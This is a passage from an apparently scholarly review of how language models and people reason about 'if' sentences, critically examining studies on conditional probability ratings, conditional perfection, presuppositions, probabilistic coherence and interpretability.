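Llama 70B barely lowered its ratings, and neither reduction is statistically different from zero. The smaller Llama was much more like people. Of the two Qwen models, the larger was closer to people on irrelevant antecedents and the smaller on opposing ones. Orth and colleagues correctly conclude that larger models don't necessarily agree better with human judgments, though the larger model in each family did come closer to people's average rating of supported conditionals. Two pairs of models are too few to establish much of a trend in either direction.

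Llama 70B apparently applied no penalty for irrelevance, yet it gave conditionals with irrelevant antecedents only 24 out of 100 on average, probably because its estimates of P(q|p) were already low for them. A rough calculation from the slopes and averages puts these estimates about 40 points lower for irrelevant antecedents than for supporting ones, compared with about 15 points lower for people.

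Llama 70B may therefore be letting relevance affect its judgments of probability. Told to suppose that Mark is wearing socks, it may be underestimating the chance that his television works because the socks don't explain it. That would be a mistake about probability, whereas people's low ratings of the conditional may only be a reaction to a misleading sentence. Researchers could check by asking the model how likely the television is to work, with and without the supposition about socks. If it reasons correctly, the two answers should be the same.

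Giving the models solved examples did not reliably make them more human-like. Llama 70B began to respond to relevance, but at high P(q|p) it rated conditionals with *opposing* antecedents 19 points above those with supporting ones. When the examples included step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 9 points in the same direction. Those reasoning examples also raised the model's average for supported conditionals from 0.04 to 0.17, closer to the human 0.19 than any other result in the study, so whether a model counts as human-like can depend on the measure used.

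The examples may partly explain this result. In them, Luisa needs ingredients for dinner and might drive to a bigger supermarket, go to a small one or go straight home. All three options affect whether she finds the ingredients, so none of the examples showed a model how to handle an irrelevant p. Orth and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and suggest using a more balanced set.

The examples also led every model to rate conditionals as more probable than acceptable, by 5 to 12 points. People made no such distinction. The human ratings are an imperfect benchmark, however, because some conditionals had ten raters and others only three.

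### Stated and computed probabilities

Researchers can ask both people and language models for a number that says how probable a conditional is. With a model, but not with a person, they can also compute the probability of the sentence as a piece of text by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word or word piece.

Orth and colleagues did this for all four models and compared the results with the ratings the models stated. For whole conditionals, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.19. Perplexity, which corrects for sentence length, correlated slightly more strongly with the ratings, between −0.08 and −0.32. These values are negative because a more predictable sentence has a lower perplexity.

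The correlations are weak because the two numbers measure different things. The computed probability measures how likely the words are to come next, which depends only partly on whether the sentence is true. If a model gives each word in a ten-word sentence a probability of 50%, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.1%, even if it is obviously true. Adding words lowers the probability further. So do other ways of saying the same thing, because "she will get sunburned" shares its probability with "she will burn" and "her skin will turn red". People also leave many truths unsaid because they are too obvious to mention.

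Conditionals add another problem, because the probability of the text "If p, then q" is the probability of writing "If p" multiplied by the probability of continuing with "then q". An unusual antecedent lowers this product even if q is certain to follow, so in this respect it behaves more like the probability of "p and q" than like P(q|p). The researchers avoided this in a separate measurement by putting p in the prompt and computing only the probability of q's words. But the correlations with the models' stated P(q|p) were still only 0.08 to 0.16, so the other problems must matter more.

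The probability that a language model assigns to a sentence as text doesn't measure whether the model believes it. If Llama 70B rates "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned" at 90 but assigns the sentence a low probability as text, the mismatch doesn't make the rating insincere. A high text probability also doesn't show that a model believes a sentence, since a popular falsehood can be very easy to predict.

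The probability a model states might also be just a likely piece of text. Ramsey and de Finetti tied degrees of belief to the bets a person would accept. A comparable standard for a model would require its stated probabilities to fit with one another and with what it goes on to do. They should also be accurate. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it says 80%. Orth and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues, who found that the probabilities chat models state are often better calibrated than those computed from their words.

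A fairer comparison would be to ask the model whether the conditional is true and compute the probability that it answers "true" rather than "false". This would remove the influence of length and wording. If that probability also differed from the stated rating, it would be unclear which of them, if either, should count as the model's belief.

### Are a model's probabilities coherent?

The probabilistic account applies only to a reasoner whose degrees of belief at least roughly obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone thinks that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning Michigan and a 66% chance of winning both Michigan and Ohio. Dividing the second number by the first gives a 110% chance of winning Ohio given a win in Michigan, which is impossible. This person has committed the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts. The disjunction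 fallacy is judging "A or B" to be less probable than A or than B.

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, tested the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 for both fallacies. Their human data came from 553 Americans who each made 78 judgments, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, about how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states and combinations of states.

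GPT-5 answered the same questions 553 times. Each prompt included one participant's age, gender, education and home state, and an instruction to answer as if nobody yet knew the result. To imitate human memory, the researchers let it see only the instructions and its seven most recent questions and answers.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when two answers should add up to 100% | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
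| Average error when four answers should add up to 100% | 125 points | 0.1 points |
| Conjunctions judged more probable than a part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Disjunctions judged less probable than a part | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The pairs of answers were about Biden and Trump winning the same state. The sets of four covered every way the two candidates could win two states. GPT-5 was far more coherent than people on every measure. Its fallacies were also milder. In more than a third of their conjunction fallacies, people rated the conjunction above *both* of its parts (a double fallacy). GPT-5 did so in only 0.5% of its conjunction fallacies.

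The near-perfect sums may be partly due to the design. The six questions about single states came first, and GPT-5 had access to its last seven answers. After giving Biden a 40% chance in Ohio, it only had to subtract that from 100 to answer for Trump. It no longer had access to those first answers when it judged most of the combinations, which is where its fallacies appeared. Imannezhad and colleagues expect the length of the memory to make little difference, but they didn't vary it. However, the human participants also answered the single-state questions together, and they were still off by 25 points on average.

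GPT-5's two kinds of fallacy were almost perfectly correlated (0.97), while people's were unrelated (0.03). Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism produces both kinds in GPT-5. They compare it to an early psychological model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory to describe how considering one event changes a person's judgment of the next. They acknowledge that the correlation could instead arise because GPT-5 made so few errors.

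There may be a simpler explanation. "Trump wins Nevada or Biden wins Georgia" is false only if Biden wins Nevada and Trump wins Georgia. If GPT-5's probabilities for these two statements add up to 100%, as they do elsewhere, then overestimating the conjunction by 5 points means underestimating the disjunction by 5 points. Every conjunction fallacy would then have a matching disjunction fallacy, which would explain why the two rates are nearly identical (18.8% and 18.7%).

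Information about the election result probably doesn't explain why GPT-5 did well. It made even fewer errors (12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions) when asked about unnamed candidates in the 2028 election, using 100 of the participant profiles. In the original version, it also gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won, so coherent probabilities can still be wrong.

If incoherence ruled out the probabilistic account for GPT-5, it would also rule it out for people, whose judgments are much less coherent. The more relevant test is whether a model's conditional probabilities agree with its other judgments. Some of the 78 questions asked for conditional probabilities, such as how likely Biden was to win Michigan given that Trump won Missouri. GPT-5's answer should equal its probability for both events divided by its probability that Trump won Missouri. The paper doesn't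 report the result of this comparison. It would also be worth asking GPT-5 to rate the sentence "If Trump wins Missouri, Biden will win Michigan", because people and the Llama and Qwen models don't always treat rating a conditional as the same task as judging the conditional probability.

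## Do models draw the unstated conclusions that people draw from "if"?

Models draw some of these conclusions, but less selectively than people do. In tests from late 2025, one group of models didn't go beyond the literal meaning of "if", while another seemed to read every "if" as "if and only if", even where that made no sense. The scoring probably makes the first group look worse than it was.

### Lawns and biscuits

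In 1971 the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky discussed the sentence "If you mow the lawn, I will give you five dollars." Most people who hear it conclude that they won't get the money if they don't mow the lawn. They read "if" as "if and only if", an inference linguists call conditional perfection.

Perfection turns two fallacies into good arguments. Suppose Paul hears the offer and doesn't mow the lawn. He concludes that he won't be five dollars richer, which is denying the antecedent (DA). If the offer includes "if you don't mow the lawn, I won't pay", he is applying modus ponens (MP) to that second conditional. A neighbor who learns that Paul got the money may conclude that he mowed the lawn, which is affirming the consequent (AC). This is also MP if the offer includes "if I pay you, you will have mowed the lawn". In *If and only if people were logical!*, Blochowiak, Castelain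 and colleagues (2022) therefore call it legitimate to accept such an argument. A model that always rejects AC and DA, as o1 did in Wang and Shi's test, is right about the form of the argument but could still misunderstand an offer.

Cariani and Rips, in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, explain that context can block the inference. If the speaker has just offered five dollars for tidying a room, nobody will think that mowing the lawn is the only way to earn the money. Perfection can also be partial. Someone who hears that the street will get slippery if you empty a bucket of oil on it may infer that it won't get slippery if you don't. But she won't infer that only oil makes streets slippery, so if she finds a slippery street, she has little reason to suspect oil.

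Perfection is more common with threats and with incentives, like this one or the ten dollars for washing a car, than with most other conditionals. In earlier experiments, people accepted AC and DA more often with promises and threats than with ordinary conditionals.

Other conditionals do not allow perfection at all. The philosopher J. L. Austin's example was "If you're hungry, there are biscuits on the sideboard," and linguists now call such sentences biscuit conditionals. The biscuits are there whether or not you are hungry, so the antecedent has no bearing on the consequent. The same was true of the sentence about Mark's socks and his television, but this one sounds natural. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) suggests that listeners assume hunger and biscuits are independent. An ordinary reading of the "if" would surprise them, so they look for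 another that makes sense of the remark. Presumably they conclude that your hunger would be a reason for mentioning the biscuits.

### When do people perfect a conditional?

The linguist Kai von Fintel proposed in 2001 that perfection depends on the question the speaker is answering. Suppose a child asks how she can earn five dollars, and her father replies, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars."

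1. People usually take an answer to be complete. If washing the dishes also paid five dollars, he would have mentioned it.
2. He knows which chores pay, so his silence isn't due to ignorance.
3. No other chore pays five dollars, so she won't get the money unless she mows the lawn.

If she had asked what would happen if she mowed the lawn, the same reply would have told her nothing about the dishes.

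Cariani and Rips ran seven experiments on this idea, and the question made no difference to people's answers. But their materials made it easy to think of other possibilities. In one scenario, Mary said that if John understood Chapter 5, he did well on a test. Even someone who had asked for all the ways he could have done well might suspect that he cheated or made lucky guesses.

*Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, by Evcen, Bale and Barner, avoided this problem by limiting the possibilities to three buttons. Participants watched a video in which Mary pressed the buttons and heard the sounds through headphones. Someone then asked her a question, and she always replied, "If you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking." Participants had to say whether the orange button also played a dog, answering "yes", "no" or "can't tell". The researchers excluded the few who answered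 "yes", so everyone in the table who didn't answer "no" answered "can't tell".

| Experiment | Situation | Answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Question varied | "Which of these buttons will play a dog sound?" | 65% |
| | "What will happen if I press the buttons?" | 29% |
| | "What will happen if I press the blue button?" | 22% |
| Mary's knowledge varied | She had tried all three buttons | 72% |
| | She hadn't tried the orange button | 21% |

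These results support von Fintel. When Mary hadn't tried the orange button, few people guessed that different buttons make different sounds, although that guess would have been just as reasonable. So guessing probably doesn't explain why people answered "no" when she had tried it.

People may not need to work through these steps each time. In *Already perfect*, Evcen and Barner had people interpret conditionals while doing a second task. Participants still perfected 92% of ordinary conditionals, but they gave biscuit conditionals the intended reading only 41% of the time, compared with 60–80% in experiments without a second task. Evcen and Barner conclude that people read "if" as "if and only if" by default, and that it takes effort to drop that reading when it doesn't fit.

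However, Blochowiak and colleagues found perfection only with some realistic sentences, so it is a weak justification for accepting AC with sentences about letters and numbers.

### Twenty-five models and 313 people

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Paolo Morosi and colleagues, May 2026) compared 313 people with 25 models on both kinds of conditional. The people were native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish. The models, tested in October and November 2025, answered in all four languages.

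In the critical trials, the antecedent was false. In one trial, nobody has mowed the lawn, and Mary has said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€." The question was, "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got 50€?" The researchers counted "no" as correct because it reflects a perfected reading. In a biscuit trial, John isn't hungry, and Mary says that if he is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. The researchers counted "yes" as the correct answer to whether there is pizza in the oven. In the control trials, the antecedent was true and the context settled whether the consequent was true.

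People and models did about equally well on the controls, but the models did much worse on the critical trials. The table gives the results for people and for three models whose exact scores the paper reports. Each model's percentage is based on 36 answers.

| | Standard conditionals: "no" | Biscuit conditionals: "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
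| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

Morosi and colleagues sort most of the models into two groups. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the truth table of the material conditional. Eight, including Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2, read both kinds of conditional as "if and only if". This reading gave them high scores on standard conditionals but led them to deny that there was pizza in the oven. The results varied little with language, although some models answered Catalan questions in English or Spanish.

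The paper also describes some models as distinguishing strongly between the two kinds of conditional, because their accuracy was more than 60 points higher on one than on the other. This is a mistake, because the correct answer was "no" for one kind and "yes" for the other. A model that always answered "no" would show a 100-point difference without distinguishing them at all. Comparing how often a model said "yes" is more informative. Llama 3.3 said "yes" in 17% of the biscuit trials and at most 3% of the standard ones, a gap of about 14 points. For people, the gap was at least 45 points.

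### "We cannot tell"

The first group's scores depend on how the researchers treated a third answer, that we can't tell. In classical logic, this answer is correct because Mary's remark leaves open whether Paul got 50 euros for something else, such as washing the car. It is also correct in the pizza example.

The researchers sorted people's typed answers into "true", "false" and "undetermined", but the models' answers only into "true" and "false". They then marked every answer as matching the target or not. The paper doesn't report how many people or models said they couldn't tell.

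Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores suggest that it usually said the information was insufficient and was marked wrong for this in both kinds of trial. If it had answered only "true" or "false", it would have said that Paul got the money in 89% of the standard trials and that there was no pizza in 97% of the biscuit trials. That is much less likely, because it would be a bizarre way to read Mary's remarks. A model that keeps to the truth table *should* score zero on the critical trials, because neither "yes" nor "no" follows.

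Morosi and colleagues acknowledge that these models are accurate at logic but object that the models ignore what people would naturally infer. They attribute this to a "Decontextualization Bias", a preference for literal meaning over context. The objection has some merit, since "can't tell" isn't very helpful when Paul plainly didn't do the work. But the best answer is probably something like "Mary doesn't say, but presumably not", which shows an understanding of both readings. Sorting answers into "true" and "false" can't give that answer proper credit.

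The question is also ambiguous. "No" can mean that Paul didn't get the money, or that Mary's remark doesn't show that he did. Some people who answered "no" may have meant the latter, and the answers from the second group of models may have the same meaning. If so, those models didn't necessarily treat "if" as "if and only if".

The biscuit sentences are also a little odd. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" is an offer, but Mary is talking *about* John, who isn't hungry. This may be why only 57% of people gave the intended answer, "yes". With people so divided, a model that answers differently isn't clearly wrong.

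The paper's other main conclusion is that a model's openness, architecture and training don't predict its performance. But the researchers tested this on overall accuracy, which evidently includes the controls. A model that got every control right would score 67% overall if it followed the truth table and 83% if it always read "if" as "if and only if". Neither strategy is more human-like in general, so it makes more sense to ask which models used which strategy. The counts below use the paper's own labels. "Hybrid" models can answer with or without a long chain of thought, and mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each word or word piece.

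| | Truth table | "If and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or hybrid models | 10 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Closed models | 8 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Mixture-of-experts models | 5 of 12 | 2 of 8 |

So models trained for reasoning seem more likely to read "if" literally, which fits the finding by Ozeki and colleagues that reasoning models follow textbook logic by default. The difference would be even larger without GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary chat model that the paper lists as a reasoning model. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sample has just twenty models and the closed ones also tend to be newer and stronger.

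The button experiment would be a better test of whether models understand what a speaker implies. Mary's words stay the same while the question and her knowledge change, and "can't tell" is an option. A model that keeps to the truth table would choose "can't tell" every time, and one that always reads "if" as "if and only if" would choose "no" every time. Only a model that takes the conversation into account would switch between the two answers as people do.

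### What a conditional takes for granted

People also infer what a speaker takes for granted. Linguists call these assumptions presuppositions. Someone who says "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" takes for granted that John has a sister. "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" is less clear. John may own a wetsuit, or he may own one only if he is a diver.

Some standard theories predict only the weaker, conditional presupposition in both cases, for example that John has a sister *if he flies to London*. But people usually conclude that he has a sister whether or not he flies. The proviso problem is to explain when and why people draw the stronger conclusion. A common suggestion is that it depends on whether the condition is relevant to what is presupposed. Being a diver makes owning a wetsuit more likely, so listeners treat the wetsuit as conditional on the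 diving. Flying to London has nothing to do with having a sister, so they take the sister for granted.

In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 120 people and four models on 90 such sentences. They paired each of 30 things a person might have, such as a brother or a wetsuit, with a relevant, a somewhat relevant and an irrelevant antecedent. People and models rated from 0 to 7 how likely the person was to have the thing. Half the people also read a line of background, for example that Jack is from Ottawa, and the models did the task with and without it.

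The table shows average ratings without the background line. Those for people are rough averages calculated from the study's statistical model.

| | Relevant | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

People gave their lowest ratings when the antecedent was irrelevant, especially for things few people own. For those, the average fell from about 5.0 with a relevant antecedent to 3.9 with an irrelevant one. GPT-5 and Gemini instead gave their highest ratings when the antecedent was irrelevant.

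GPT-5 rated the likelihood that Jack has a wetsuit at 6 whether the sentence began "If Jack is a scuba diver" or "If Sara likes coffee". Its explanation relied on the words "his wetsuit" and on general knowledge about what people own. Azin and colleagues criticize this as a reliance on verbal cues without real sensitivity to relevance.

But the suggestion about relevance, which the researchers use to motivate their design, supports GPT-5's ratings. If liking coffee has nothing to do with owning a wetsuit, a speaker who mentions "her wetsuit" takes for granted that Sara has one. The instructions also told everyone to assume the speaker was honest and reliable. On this view, irrelevant antecedents should get *higher* ratings, as they did from GPT-5 and Gemini. People may have been reacting to how strange the sentences were, much as they give low ratings to conditionals about socks and televisions.

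No model matched people closely. With the background line, Qwen's ratings correlated most strongly with people's (0.38), followed by Llama's (0.30) and Gemini's (0.26), while GPT-5's did not correlate significantly. Llama's ratings had the smallest average error, 1.14 points on the eight-point scale.

### Checking the written reasoning

The models also had to explain their ratings step by step. The researchers wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions based on linguistic theory, with 52 for the basic version and 59 for the version with background. The questions included whether the model had considered how relevant the antecedent was to the presupposition, and whether its rating agreed with its explanation. A Claude Haiku model then applied the checklist to every explanation.

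With the background line, GPT-5 met 63% of the criteria, Gemini 61%, Llama 41% and Qwen 39%. So Qwen, whose ratings correlated best with people's, scored lowest for reasoning, while the ratings of GPT-5, which scored highest, had no significant correlation with people's. Azin and colleagues infer that the smaller models may be matching patterns in text rather than working out what the speaker means. In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion about four small models they trained on presuppositions. But most items in that study had the same correct label, so a model could agree with people fairly often just by always giving that label.

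The checklist may also measure something other than good reasoning. Its questions come from theories of presupposition, and people's ratings didn't follow the pattern that the suggestion about relevance predicts. An explanation that met every criterion could therefore lead to a rating unlike a person's. Azin and colleagues acknowledge this possible mismatch. They also acknowledge that larger models may simply be better at putting reasoning into words.

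The scoring wasn't very precise either. Two doctoral students in linguistics checked 5% of the explanations. They agreed with each other on 89% of the yes-or-no judgments but with the Claude model on only 79%. The scores are probably precise enough to support the gap of about 20 points between the larger and smaller models, but not the differences of one or two points within each pair.

The paper's description of the background line's effect also contradicts its results. According to the text, the line generally improved the explanations, with notable gains for Llama and Qwen in accuracy and in handling presuppositions. In the results, both models did worse in those categories, and all four models had lower total scores. Part of the drop in total scores comes from extra questions about the use of background, on which no model scored above about 30%.

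## Does similar behaviour show that models reason as people do?

Similar answers are weak evidence of similar reasoning, because a model can reach human-like answers in other ways. It may have read the problem and its solution in training, or learned to imitate what people write. Researchers have begun to trace how models solve simple logical problems, but nobody knows in comparable detail how people solve them.

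### From the same answers to the same process

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) describe an argument they find throughout research that uses neural networks to explain the mind.

1. If a model's behavior correlates with people's, the model does what people do.
2. This model's behavior correlates with people's.
3. So this model does what people do.

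The argument is valid because it is modus ponens (MP), but its first premise is doubtful. Very different mechanisms can produce the same results, as they do in a quartz watch and a pendulum clock. Guest and Martin suspect that nobody explicitly believes the premise about anything as complex as the brain.

The conditional "if a model reasons as people do, its answers will resemble theirs" is more plausible than its reverse. But using it to conclude from similar answers that a model reasons as people do is affirming the consequent (AC).

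On the probabilistic account, affirming the consequent (AC) can still be a reasonable inference. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a model reasons as people do, and that if it does, its answers are certain to match theirs. If a model that reasons differently would match only 10% of the time, finding a match raises our confidence that the model reasons as people do to 81%. If it would match 80% of the time, our confidence rises only to 35%. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how likely a model is to match people without reasoning as they do. It also depends on whether the answers really match, which can be hard to establish.

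### Problems the model has already read

Many textbooks explain both the correct answer to Wason's card problem and the usual mistake, so a model could reproduce either from memory. GPT-4 probably recalled the correct answer when it solved the original problem more often than the postage version.

Researchers guard against memorization by writing new problems, using made-up words or changing the rules of a familiar task. The first two precautions have often made little difference. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new selection problems and still found that models did better with realistic rules, so memorized problems can't explain that advantage. In Holliday and colleagues' test, models mostly gave similar answers whether the sentences used ordinary or made-up words.

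Changing the rules of a task can make more difference. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to translate English into Pig Latin, a word game with several versions. It got 42% right with the most common version and 23% with a rare one. It also did much better at decoding a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places than one that shifts each letter 12 places. The 12-place cipher is no harder in principle, but the 13-place cipher is over 100 times more common in internet text.

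A model that does worse on an altered task hasn't necessarily memorized the original. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that models did at least as well as the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. They concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version tested an extra skill, counting positions, which models do badly without tools.

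*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models often fail when researchers slightly modify a task, and contrasts this brittleness with human thinking. But people are also sensitive to some changes, such as replacing drinking ages with letters and numbers in the selection task. To show that a model is unlike people, researchers need to test both on the altered task and compare how far their scores fall.

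### Unequal conditions

People in an experiment usually get instructions, and often practice and feedback, while a model may get only the question. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers too quickly attribute a model's failure to a lack of ability when something incidental to the task may have caused it. They call this mistake auxiliary oversight and count it as a form of anthropocentric bias, in which researchers apply human standards to models without good reason.

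Preparation can affect how people and models compare on a test of grammar. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", several words earlier. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than models did, but the people had received training and feedback, while the models had no introduction to the task. When Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The original human advantage seems to have come largely from the difference in preparation.

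Models can get unfair help too. Solved examples eliminated one of gpt-oss-20b's errors in the selection task, but most human participants never see such examples.

It is less clear whether a model should write out its reasoning. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), a study of memory and attention in models, left out reasoning models and chains of thought "for better parity with human studies". But people can think for a while before they answer, even if they write nothing down, whereas a model that has to answer at once can do only a limited amount of computation. Millière and Rathkopf compare the difference between answering at once and writing out the reasoning to the difference between solving a mathematics problem in one's head and on paper.

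The choice can determine whether a model seems to reason as people do. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested models on syllogisms, which are arguments with premises such as "All canines are dogs". People tend to judge a syllogism valid if they believe its conclusion. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly.

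| Syllogism | Answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 98% | 100% |

When the model answered at once, it was on average 35 points more accurate if belief and logic favored the same answer. With a chain of thought, the advantage was about 10 points. So the size of a model's human-like bias can depend on whether it uses a chain of thought.

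Even the order of the sentences in a prompt can affect a model's accuracy. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models problems with facts ("A is True, B is False") and a logical formula. Qwen3-8B got 87.0% right when the facts came first and 74.2% when the formula came first. Mistral 7B did slightly better with the formula first. A comparison based on one prompt could therefore make a model look more or less like people than another equally reasonable prompt would. Using several prompts and giving people the same versions would reduce this problem.

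### How many participants is a model?

In a human study, each participant is a new draw from a population, so the results can support conclusions about other people. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) notes that researchers have to decide on principle whether a language model counts as one participant or many.

Suppose they ask one model the same question 553 times, the number of runs that Imannezhad and colleagues used for GPT-5. This reveals a lot about that model but little about models in general. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a correction from survey research called the design effect:

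design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers from each model, and ρ measures how much more alike one model's answers are than answers from different models. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. If ρ is 0.5, the 553 answers are equivalent to about two independent answers. Imannezhad and colleagues drew conclusions mainly about GPT-5, so this doesn't undermine their results, but it would matter for a claim about all language models.

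Researchers can instead treat each model as one participant, but they usually test too few models for this. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, a significance test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. The usual minimum is about 50 groups (here, models), and Holliday and colleagues tested 29.

Models also aren't independent of one another. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a task in which people list words that start with a given letter. Models from different companies used largely the same words, and the overlap between Anthropic's models reached 0.90. Neither single models nor groups of models reproduced the full variety of people's answers.

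People accept modus tollens about 60% of the time with abstract sentences. This may be because six people in ten always accept it and the rest never do, or because each person accepts it 60% of the time. A model that accepts it in 60 of 100 runs matches the average in both cases, but it behaves like an individual person only in the second.

Asking each person more than once can tell these cases apart. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used data from an experiment in which people twice chose the color they most associated with a word. People generally varied less between their own two choices than from one another. The researchers simulated 150 people with each of ten small models, either by making the output more random or by describing a different person in each prompt. None of the models came close to human diversity. Researchers could run the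 same check on MT by giving people and models each problem twice.

### Learning a rule from examples

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compares how people and models form logical rules. It uses an experiment in which people learned a made-up word such as "wudsy". Participants saw small sets of shapes, judged which ones were wudsy, and then learned the correct answers. The rule might be "blue or small", or it might depend on the other shapes in the set, as in "the only blue object". The experiment had 112 rules, and about 22 people saw each list of examples. The models received the shapes as text.

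Some models learned about as well as people. Over the last quarter of each list, GPT-4 labeled 98.7% of objects correctly for rules about single objects, compared with 93.2% for people. For rules that required comparing objects, it labeled 73.7% correctly, compared with 79.2% for people. In an earlier study by Ellis, GPT-4 did much worse than people on the same material. Loo and colleagues suggest that different prompts, or updates to GPT-4, may explain why the results differ.

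They then compared GPT-4 with a Bayesian model, previously the best account of how people do this task. The Bayesian model combines built-in logical operators such as "and", "or" and "not" into possible rules, and assigns each rule a probability based on the examples. GPT-4 had to state its rule in words each time it labeled a set. In the table, the first two figures for rules about comparisons are based on a sample of those rules.

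| | GPT-4, single objects | Bayesian, single objects | GPT-4, comparisons | Bayesian, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that agreed with its own rule | 96.3% | 90.2% | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Earlier examples its rule accounted for | 90.1% | 95.7% | 76.6% | 88.9% |
| Final rules equivalent to the true rule | 44.1% | 82.4% | 0% | 22.7% |

GPT-4 tended to state longer rules than the Bayesian model. When the rule was "circle or blue", the Bayesian model gave exactly that, while GPT-4 gave the equivalent "blue or (yellow or green circle)". When the rule involved a comparison, GPT-4 combined features of earlier examples and never found the true rule.

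We don't know which kind of rule is more human. The participants in the original experiment also described their rules, but their descriptions were much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be using.

The researchers trained another model, Gemma 7B, further on human answers and tested how well it matched people's answers on new lists of examples. It explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers and fitted them better than the Bayesian model did. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it explained only 57.6%, so its good fit didn't come just from learning the rules. The version trained on human answers fitted about as well on 20 rules left out of its training. But the extra training hardly helped with a rule about which color was in the majority, an idea absent from the training.

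Loo and colleagues conclude that language models fit human behavior at least as well as the Bayesian model and may amount to a different theory of logical thought. The first claim is well supported for this task, although Gemma needed training on human answers. The Bayesian model was also fitted to human data, but the researchers adjusted about 2% of Gemma's parameters, or more than a hundred million. A system that flexible might learn to reproduce people's mistakes without making them for the same reasons.

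The second part is more speculative. GPT-4 stated the unusual rules, while Gemma matched people's answers, so the study doesn't show that one model does both. The prompt also asked for the rule before the labels, so GPT-4 could apply the rule it had just written, which makes its consistency less impressive.

A preliminary student project, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), had a small Llama model give a label before stating its rule. When the researchers swapped the label, the stated rule changed about 90% of the time. The model seems to have written its rule to fit the label, though it was also poor at the task.

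Contrary evidence also comes from research on learning. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland gave people and models the same new material to learn. People applied what they had learned to new cases, while the models, after further training, mostly failed to.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also examine a model's internal steps directly. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. In activation patching, researchers copy one layer's internal state from one run into another and see whether the answer changes.

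In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) used this method on instructions such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They started with a run where the number was above 5, so the answer was "dog", then copied in states from two other runs where the answer was "cat". In one, the number was too low. In the other, the number still met the condition, but the rule had "dog" and "cat" swapped. At certain middle layers, copying from the first run nearly always changed the answer to "cat", but copying from the second almost never did. These layers therefore record whether the condition is true, not which word to output. The result met the researchers' criterion in 17 of 18 combinations of three models and six languages.

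Thavarasa and Sukumar found no equally general step for carrying out the "then" part. An internal pattern that switched "dog" and "cat" didn't switch "fox" and "owl". They point out that correct answers alone could not have revealed this arrangement. Obeying an instruction is simpler than judging what follows from an uncertain statement, so the result may not extend to the inferences that psychologists study.

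*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) traced how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". This task is close to chaining two conditionals.

1. Early layers favor "B", repeating the first premise.
2. Other parts of the model detect that "B" occurs in both premises.
3. A further part suppresses "B", and the model answers "C".

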